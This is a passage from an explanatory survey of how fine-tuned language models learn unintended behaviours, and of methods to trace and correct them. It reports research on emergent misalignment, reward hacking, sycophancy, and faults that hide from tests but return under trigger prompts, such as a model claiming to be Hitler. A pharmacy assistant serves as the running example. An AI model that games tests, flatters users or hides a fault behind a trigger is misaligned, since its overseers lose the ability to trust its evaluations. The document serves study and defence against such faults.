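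1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes prompts that fit them.
2. The tested model answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails the rubric.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far.
4. Each attribute gets a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

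Suppose SURF has kept a yes-or-no question about arithmetic that scored 90, a yes-or-no question about history that scored 80, and an informal question about arithmetic that scored 20. The weights are 170 for yes-or-no questions, 110 for arithmetic, 80 for history and 20 for informality. The next round draws the yes-or-no attribute about 45 percent of the time, so the search shifts towards attributes that make the model fail.

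Murray and colleagues searched for five behaviours in places where they didn't belong: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing. The table shows the percentage of 75 final outputs that failed the rubric:

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
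|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. At the typical settings, 15 parallel searches of 5 to 15 rounds try between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, and the table covers only the 75 that survived. A low figure is also ambiguous because the search may have missed failures, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge for mathematics.

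The failures were mostly systematic. The researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Except in mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

The results of a search like this also depend on its rubric. The rubric for contradiction includes, as an example of a significant failure, an answer denying that Eli Whitney invented the light bulb. That denial is correct, although the answer then credits the wrong person. The pharmacy staff should have a pharmacist check the rubric and read a sample of the failures before they look for a cause.

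### Matching failures to training examples with TURF

TURF starts with one failed answer and looks for training answers that resemble it. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short attributes for every prompt and ten for every answer in the training data. TURF groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. It then takes four steps:

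1. One judge model describes the failed answer in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which does see the rubric, picks the three most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of those three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among the matching examples.
4. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

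The first judge does not see the rubric because a judge that has read it tends to repeat it in descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions", which match nothing useful.

When Tülu 3 answered an elaborately worded language question with code, the cluster for formal, elaborate vocabulary had 831 hits out of 1,000. The cluster for questions about a model's creator had only 212 when Tülu 3 said its own makers had built another company's model.

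The smaller count is arguably the stronger evidence. Examples about the model's identity are so rare in the data that a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none. The counts aren't adjusted for how common a feature is, so a feature present in half of all prompts would get about 500 hits by chance. Anyone using the method should compare each count with the feature's share of the whole dataset.

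Sometimes the examples TURF finds are simply bad, so nobody has to work out a subtle trigger for the behaviour. For example, Tülu 3 occasionally answers a plain question with a short story, and its training data includes a parent's question about encouraging a child to read, answered with a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure".

### Auditing the data with a sparse autoencoder

An audit can look for suspicious links in the data before anyone has seen a failure. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be the model in training. As it reads each example, the sparse autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features become active. The audit then measures how closely each pair of features is linked:

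link = log[p(both) / (p(first) × p(second))] / −log p(both)

The result is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each appear in 1 percent of examples and appear together in 0.8 percent, the result is about 0.91. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those links are obvious.

The researchers auditing 10,000 Tülu 3 examples found that features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. They read the examples and traced the correlation to Tülu 3's stock phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tülu 3's developers had given to the model that wrote the examples.

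The 61,500 features form almost 1.9 billion possible pairs. Many strong links will therefore be coincidental or uninteresting, and somebody has to read the examples behind them. The audit also can't find a pattern if the reader model has no feature for it. A link in the data only predicts what the trained model will learn, and the prediction may be wrong.

Preference data allows a more direct comparison. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test which features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, since training will push the model towards those features. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports that the predictions closely matched what models learned (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect). In Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the Olmo models, the researchers found examples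 that reward compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction. They also found that training would make the model produce more web links on sensitive topics, and almost all of those links turned out to be invented.

Goodfire sells a tool based on this method, so its account deserves some caution. In its best check, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to the training data until the model brought them up in about half its answers, and the audit found this planted fault. But a planted fault is more uniform than most natural ones and probably easier to find.

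### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if developers removed one training example and retrained. It uses gradients, which are lists of how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. When two texts have similar gradients, training on one also makes the other more likely. The formula is

influence = gᵃ · H⁻¹ gᵉ

where gᵃ is the gradient for the answer under investigation and gᵉ the gradient for the training example. H, the Hessian, records how the gradients themselves change as the weights change.

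Suppose a model has two weights and H has no effect. If the answer's gradient is (2, −1) and an example's is (3, −1), the influence is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so the example made the answer more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −3, so it made the answer less likely. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

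The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method works anyway. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained small models with and without every sentence that had it. They then checked whether influence functions identified the sentences the models had learned the property from. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. The study covers pretraining, so the results may differ for fine-tuning.

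A common error is to favour examples that share the answer's wording. If the pharmacy investigated the nurse's question this way, harmless examples about milligrams might rank highest.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on emergent misalignment, retraining 12 times for each version of the data. Training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice made an Olmo 3 model give misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

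The scores are therefore informative, but the first result suggests that the harm doesn't come from just a few examples. After the worst fifth of the bad advice was removed, the rest did nearly as much harm. The most influential examples also differed between models, and scores worked best on the model that produced them, so scores computed with a small model may not apply to the one the hospital uses.

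### Scoring data against a direction

If the unwanted behaviour is a trait such as flattery, developers can score each training example against that trait's direction inside the model. The team behind persona vectors did this before training, with a score that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, call the projection difference:

score = v · (a_training − a_own)

Here v is the direction, a_training is the average of the model's internal numbers for the training answer, and a_own is the same average for the answer the model would have written itself. If the training answer measures 4 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 3, and training will probably make the model more flattering. If the model's own answer already measures 3.8, the score is only 0.2, and training on the example will probably change the model's flattery very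 little.

A faster version leaves out the model's own answer, so it gives both examples a score of 4. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for the faster version, 142 for the projection difference and 1,161 for influence functions. At those rates, the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's data would take about 15 hours, 37 hours and 13 days, respectively.

Kowal and colleagues also combined the two approaches by calculating each example's influence on a direction instead of on a single answer. This worked best in retraining tests with deliberately contaminated data, though the scores that take less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

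All these scores depend on someone naming the right trait in advance. They can also flag text that does little harm, such as the villain stories that Vetter and colleagues collected.

### Comparing the model before and after training

Developers who have kept both versions of a model can look for what changed inside it, but most of the changes have nothing to do with the fault. Vetter and colleagues compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject. Even so, most of the 200 features that grew the most were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. A feature's growth also didn't predict how strongly it affected misalignment, so the feature that grew the most is not necessarily the most likely cause.

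The comparison is more useful when it starts from a known change in behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies an Olmo 2 model that started complying with certain harmful requests after preference tuning. The researchers subtracted the internal numbers for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's answers, which gave a direction for the new behaviour. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the new behaviour.

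In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 percent. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced it by 78 percent, which suggests that many had the wrong answer marked as preferred. The researchers traced much of the problem to 4 of the 20 models that generated the data.

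Ranking the data this way cost about $30, against $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judge model, although those two did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. These results are better evidence than a test with a planted fault, because nobody put the behaviour there on purpose. *The model organism lottery* cites findings that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's internal numbers, so tests on specially trained models may make such comparisons look easier than they are.

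### When removing the examples changes nothing

Retraining without the suspected examples sometimes has no effect. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven resulting habits, such as using bold text and telling people their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with influence functions, probes, internal numbers and a judge model, then removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples, with refusal the clear exception.

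Every method did better than random removal when the same team used it to filter a mixture of 6,000 harmless examples and 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. Removing half the data cut misaligned answers from 18.7 percent to 13.9 percent when the half was chosen at random, 12.2 percent with influence functions, 2.7 percent with a probe and zero with the judge.

Poor rankings may explain part of the failure on the seven habits. The judge's published instructions for the "feelings are valid" habit tell it to look for deference and compliance, which are only loosely related. But in a test that didn't depend on any ranking, the researchers deleted all the bold formatting from the training data, and the retrained model used bold text just as often. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits.

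Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model already had these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like training elicits that persona. Olmo 3's middle stage of base training had included Tülu 3's data. The model learned the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the fine-tuning data instead, and removing the phrase from that data was enough to stop the behaviour.

It is therefore worth checking the original model before searching the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee started the original model's reasoning with "Okay," to make it act more like an assistant. This closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model for some habits, but none of the gap for refusal. The explanation is incomplete, because telling people that their feelings are valid also seemed newly taught, yet removing examples didn't reduce it. The experiments used an adapter and about 1 percent of the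 full dataset, so full-scale training might give different results.

### What makes the search hard

A model may rely on a feature that no person would think of. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects most correct small sums, but Murray and colleagues found that it tends to accept those where the two numbers are equal or one is twice the other. A developer who tested only "Is 4+4=8?" would miss the problem.

The failure may also appear only in contexts that resemble the training data. After preference tuning on Dolci, a model began to praise users who asked nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. Goodfire's general tests didn't show this change because they averaged over ordinary questions, on which the model flattered users about as much as before.

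Datasets interact, as they did when the rest of CoCoNot made Tülu 3 more likely to deny true inventions. Removing one dataset at a time can miss a fault that two of them produce together, but testing every combination of ten datasets would mean testing 1,023 combinations. Later training stages also strengthen or weaken what earlier ones taught, so a developer who sees a fault only in the finished model may search the wrong stage.

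Retraining could settle most of these questions if it took less compute. *LoRIF (2026)* describes an experiment that measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024. The experiment needed 2,550 training runs to average out random variation. If the pharmacy staff tested five suspected triggers, each against its own random removal, and trained 12 times for each removal, as Paulo and colleagues did, they would need 120 runs.

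### Two searches at OpenAI

Developers can usually withdraw a faulty model much faster than they can explain the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and had noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

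On May 2, OpenAI had only an "early assessment" of the cause. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

The tests before release had been misleading. Scores on standard evaluations were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the good results and had no release test for flattery. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so if people rate flattery highly, both will favour it.

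OpenAI took months to find out why ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often. It first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of the word had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The word was still rare enough that the company wasn't alarmed. It investigated again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time traced the habit to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality.

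OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign of the behaviour. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and that model showed the same behaviour. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Searching only for "goblin" would therefore have missed part of the pattern, and good examples would have been lost if every one that mentioned an animal had been deleted.

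### The nurse's question

Finding the cause is easier for the pharmacy than for OpenAI, because the pharmacy has far fewer examples and can retrain an adapter with little compute. The staff should first ask the original model the nurse's question, several times and in several wordings. If that model also rejects correct sums, the pharmacy's own data isn't the main cause.

If only the fine-tuned assistant wrongly contradicts questions, the staff can collect the training answers that open with a contradiction and list what their questions have in common. They should compare each feature's share of those questions with its share of the whole dataset. For example, perhaps 90 percent of the contradicted questions begin with "Is", compared with 10 percent overall. The staff can then ask about the same doses without opening with "Is" and see whether the wrong contradictions stop.

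If they do, the staff should retrain several times without the suspected examples, and several times without the same number of randomly chosen ones. After each run, they need to measure how often the model wrongly rejects a sum and how often it correctly rejects a false premise, since removing the examples might reduce both. They can do all of this even through a commercial service that hides the model's internal numbers, if they have kept every version of their training data and can still query the original model.

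## Preventing and correcting unintended lessons

Developers can prevent or correct an unintended pattern by changing the training data, changing how the model trains on it, or repairing the finished model. Most of these remedies can make the pattern disappear from ordinary tests, but several leave it in place for prompts that resemble the training data, so a clean test result can be misleading. The pharmacy staff have this problem with the assistant that tells nurses their correct sums are wrong.

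### Changing the data

If developers know which examples caused a fault, they can remove those examples and retrain the model. Removal suits bad examples better than good ones with a bad side effect, because it also removes the lesson the examples were meant to teach.

Automatic screening can't replace that knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened their two sets of answers, which asserted the same false facts but caused different amounts of misalignment. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2 percent of either set, though it flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. Scores from persona vectors did reflect the falsehoods, but they were about the same for both sets.

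Counterexamples are prompts that contain the trigger, paired with ordinary answers. Writing them requires knowing the trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes that included no counterexamples. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. The safe recipes looked just like the poisonous ones, but they couldn't break the link to fish because the rule "poison the dish if it contains fish" still predicted every answer in the training data, whereas safe fish recipes would have contradicted it.

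Adding unrelated good examples has the same weakness. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations, and even with 90 percent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same prompt, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

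Developers who don't know the trigger can vary the features most likely to matter. For example, they could choose each question's opening words and layout at random, regardless of whether its premise is true. These features then can't predict the answer, so the model gains nothing by relying on them. The method covers only features that developers think of, and they would probably not think of the number patterns that affect Claude Haiku 4.5.

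### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait, without changing the examples themselves. Developers then omit the prompt when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model often wrote in capitals afterwards but almost never in Spanish.

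The likely reason is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the answer a high probability. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the update raises the word's score by 0.99 of a step. If the prompt has raised the probability to 0.95, the score rises by only 0.05 of a step. The capitals are still improbable even with the prompt, so the model still learns them.

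Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A similar link between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. The prompt has to describe the unwanted trait. One saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but one saying only that users often ask for code did not.

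Inoculation is therefore a poor choice for traits that a prompt can't bring out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes adapters as an alternative, reports that its prompts often failed to make a model give bad advice before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refused.

Developers can also inoculate only the examples that show the trait, using a filter to mark them. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), bad examples that the filter missed made the trait appear in ordinary use, and the problem got worse as the filter missed more. Wrongly marking good examples made little difference, so marking too many examples is safer than marking too few.

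The pharmacy might use inoculation if its pharmacists had written accurate corrections in an irritable tone. A training prompt such as "You are short-tempered with users" could let the assistant learn the corrections without the tone. Asking a language model to rewrite the examples politely would also work, and would remove the irritable tone from the data.

### How an inoculated trait comes back

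An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code. The trained model then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original model did not.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. The team trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in seven of them the rate fell to 1 percent or less. When the researchers used that prompt again after training, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made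 the models say they were Hitler. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these figures don't show what usually happens.

Less of the trait remained when the training answers were close to what the model would have written itself. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 21.6 percent of the time after training on wrong trivia answers written by another model, and 11.6 percent of the time after training on wrong answers it had written itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. These two effects may partly explain Anthropic's better results, which Dubiński and colleagues cite. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and reasoning, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. But Anthropic measured this without the training prompt.

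Betley's teaching control has a similar problem. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class was almost never misaligned on standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like requests for class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. A pharmacy that trains a model to write wrong doses as teaching examples should therefore test it with teaching requests about other subjects.

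Some researchers use an invented token as the training prompt because users are unlikely to type it by accident. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), none of 1,040 typed prompts put one model into the same internal state as the token. But the method failed on two tasks, and on one of them the models agreed with users' wrong answers more often than after ordinary inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that related cues could still trigger the behaviour. A system prompt with a sandbox cue raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.38 on questions like the training data.

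### Removing or adding a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a chosen direction from the model's internal numbers throughout training. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the list of numbers for one token, the model continues with

new h = h − (h · v) × v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers receive no component along v, so training can't improve the answers by strengthening that component.

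Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that the method reduced misaligned answers from 4.0 to 0.5 percent in a 32-billion-weight model trained on insecure code. It also reduced the share of vulnerable code from 93.9 to 84.8 percent, although writing such code counts as the intended task in this test. Someone must identify the unwanted direction before using the method, which also blocks any legitimate use of that direction. Nadaf's removal of a whole persona subspace did far more harm, because the model didn't learn its narrow task at all.

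Preventive steering, from Anthropic's work on persona vectors, adds the unwanted direction during training and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose a model starts at 0 along an "evil" direction and the training answers are most probable at 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they move the model to 3. If developers add the 3 during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation.

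Subtracting the direction during training can increase misalignment, because the weights may change to compensate. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model where this raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, though with only one run per condition.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The first two columns of figures are for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, trained on subtly harmful medical advice. The other columns are from separate training on harmless tasks, and the last column is for a 3-billion-weight model that scored 66.3 percent before training. All figures are percentages.

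| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions | Correct algebra with swapped operators | Correct school mathematics after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 90.7 |
| Adding the evil direction | 0.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 91.0 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
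| 5% general examples, chosen at random | 4.4 | 52.0 | 28.5 | 91.3 |
| 5% general examples, selected | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | Not tested |

The selected examples are ordinary answers to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. Kaczér and colleagues consider using these examples the best remedy overall. Doing so adds about 5 percent to the training, and the candidate examples must also be scored once. An inoculation prompt adds almost no computation, and computing the evil direction took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

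Preventive steering was the most effective remedy on general questions but ruined the reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that the model wrote its own practice answers while the evil direction was active, so it learned to work with a direction that was removed after training. The penalty resembles the self-distillation that protected old facts, but it stopped the model from learning algebra in which familiar symbols had new meanings.

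The researchers count it as a success when a model still gives harmful medical answers, because they want to stop bad behaviour from spreading without blocking the narrow task. A hospital would not consider this a success. With the selected examples, about half of the answers to medical questions were still misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent before training. These remedies can keep the effects of bad data from spreading, but the errors still have to be removed from the data.

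### Finding the unwanted direction without labels

A method called GRASP, published in May 2026 by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, looks for the unwanted pattern in the weight changes from an ordinary fine-tuning run. It assumes that this pattern is the same in every example, while the task has many different parts. Suppose 100 examples of insecure code cover four kinds of flaw equally, and all have the same malicious intent. If each feature pushes the weights by one unit per example, the intent adds up to 100 units in one direction, while each kind of flaw adds up to only 25. The method works as follows:

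1. Fine-tune an adapter in the ordinary way.
2. At each place where the adapter changes the weights, find the largest single component of the change. It consists of an input pattern v, which the change responds to, and an output pattern u, which it produces.
3. Discard the adapter and start again from the original model.
4. At every step of the new run, remove that component from the gradient g before updating the weights:

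new g = g − (uᵀ g v) × u vᵀ

This stops the model from relying more on the pattern but doesn't remove any reliance it already had. The team proves that, under its assumptions, a task made up of r equally strong parts loses at most about 1/√r of its training signal, or about a fifth for 25 parts.

They tested GRASP on three datasets:

| Training data | Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
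|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Vulnerable code (the task) | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Match to the training style, out of 5 | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on politics | 33.6% | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| | Substance of financial advice, out of 5 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

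GRASP lowered task performance only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the financial test it did better, but both methods left the model giving worse advice than before, so it might have been better not to train on Reddit posts at all. The researchers chose datasets likely to meet their assumptions. They also tested for misalignment with general questions, so they could have missed misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the training data.

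GRASP needs about twice as much training, and someone still has to judge whether the pattern it finds is unwanted. In the pharmacy's false-premise examples, the most consistent pattern is contradicting the user, which is what the staff wanted to teach, so GRASP might remove the intended lesson.

### Repairs after training

A system prompt is the quickest fix, but the ones that Murray and colleagues tried reduced Claude's failures without eliminating them. The experiments with inoculated models show that harmless-looking system prompts can also bring a behaviour back.

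Further fine-tuning can greatly reduce a fault without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Misalignment nearly vanished on the standard questions, but with the Python layout the rate was 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without it. They also cite a worse case from Anthropic, in which safety training on conversations removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

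Weight edits have done worse. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona out of misaligned models:

- **Separating the persona from the ability to portray one.** Removing what should have been the persona alone reduced the ability to portray a bad character more than it reduced general misalignment.
- **Subtracting the persona's part of the weight change.** This part made up only 0.3 percent of the change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment.
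- **Blocking the weights that write to the persona's directions.** The model looked repaired, but adding the persona back at the same low strength as before revived the behaviour.

The last test is a useful check on any repair, because a disposition that developers have really removed should take a stronger push to bring back. In the edited model, about 97 percent of the persona direction had re-formed inside the space that Nadaf had cleared. All three edits used the same method to locate the persona in the weights, and only in one 14-billion-weight model, so a better-aimed edit might still work.

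### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, usually by training it on its own answers. It needs few or no labelled examples, and it might help an assistant that accepts a sum as correct in one wording but rejects it in another. But it can also strengthen a fault, as Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

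One study tested seven methods on 108 models, each trained to have one of four faults. With the five methods that generate new training answers, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) decreased in 63 percent of runs, and emergent misalignment in 72 percent. Sycophancy, here agreeing with users' wrong answers, decreased in only 25 percent and usually increased. Reliance on spurious correlations decreased in half the runs, no better than chance.

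Africa and Mani suggest that making a model agree with itself increased sycophancy but reduced reward hacking because sycophancy was the more stable fault. Sycophantic answers followed much the same template each time, while reward hacking took many forms. As a control, they trained each model on a single answer it had given to each prompt, without choosing or revising the answer. This also reduced reward hacking but didn't increase sycophancy, which suggests that choosing or revising answers entrenches sycophancy.

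The sycophancy experiment had nearly the opposite problem to the pharmacy's. Its training data contained only users with correct answers, and the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. The pharmacy's data contained only false premises, which could teach the assistant to deny true statements. If it denies a true statement in most wordings, consistency training could spread the denial to the rest.

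Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama base models but, reassuringly, hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to the pharmacy's assistant. The researchers still recommend safety tests after the training. Compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, though the average went from almost zero to a level that was still fairly low.

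### The assistant that denies true statements

The pharmacy's assistant has learned a useful behaviour but uses it in the wrong places. An inoculation prompt such as "You contradict everything users say", or the removal of a "contradiction" direction, would probably weaken the corrections that the staff want to keep. The assistant needs examples that show where contradiction should stop, so the staff should try matched counterexamples first:

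1. Restore the version from before the false-premise training. If that isn't possible, add a system prompt telling the assistant to check a statement before disputing it.
2. Give each false-premise example a true counterpart with nearly the same wording, and choose openings and layouts at random for each pair.
3. Retrain from the original model. More training on top of the faulty assistant could leave some denials in place.

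The staff should again measure both corrections of false statements and denials of true ones, with separate figures for each wording. They need many answers to detect a rare fault. If 0.41 percent of answers were faulty, as in GPT-4o after its further training, a sample of 100 would include a faulty one only about a third of the time. The staff would need about 730 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

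These tests can show whether the fault has only moved:

| Test | Sign that the fault has moved |
|---|---|
| True statements in the exact layout of the old training examples | Denials return only in that layout |
| True statements with the hospital's system prompt removed or replaced | Denials return, so the prompt was hiding them |
| True statements about drugs, and in languages, that the new examples didn't cover | The assistant has learned a list of exceptions |
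| True statements after an instruction to watch for mistakes, or to ignore them | Mentioning mistakes has become a trigger |
| False statements from a user who insists on them | The assistant now agrees too easily |

Staff who can see the model's internal numbers can add Nadaf's check. They steer the original, faulty and repaired assistants towards contradiction and compare how much steering each one needs before it denies true statements. If the repaired assistant needs as little steering as the faulty one, the repair has probably hidden the fault.

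If denials return only in the old layout, the staff should add true statements in that layout and retrain. If denials keep appearing in new places, it may be better to drop the false-premise training and use a prompt that reminds the assistant to check each premise, even if the assistant misses a few false ones.
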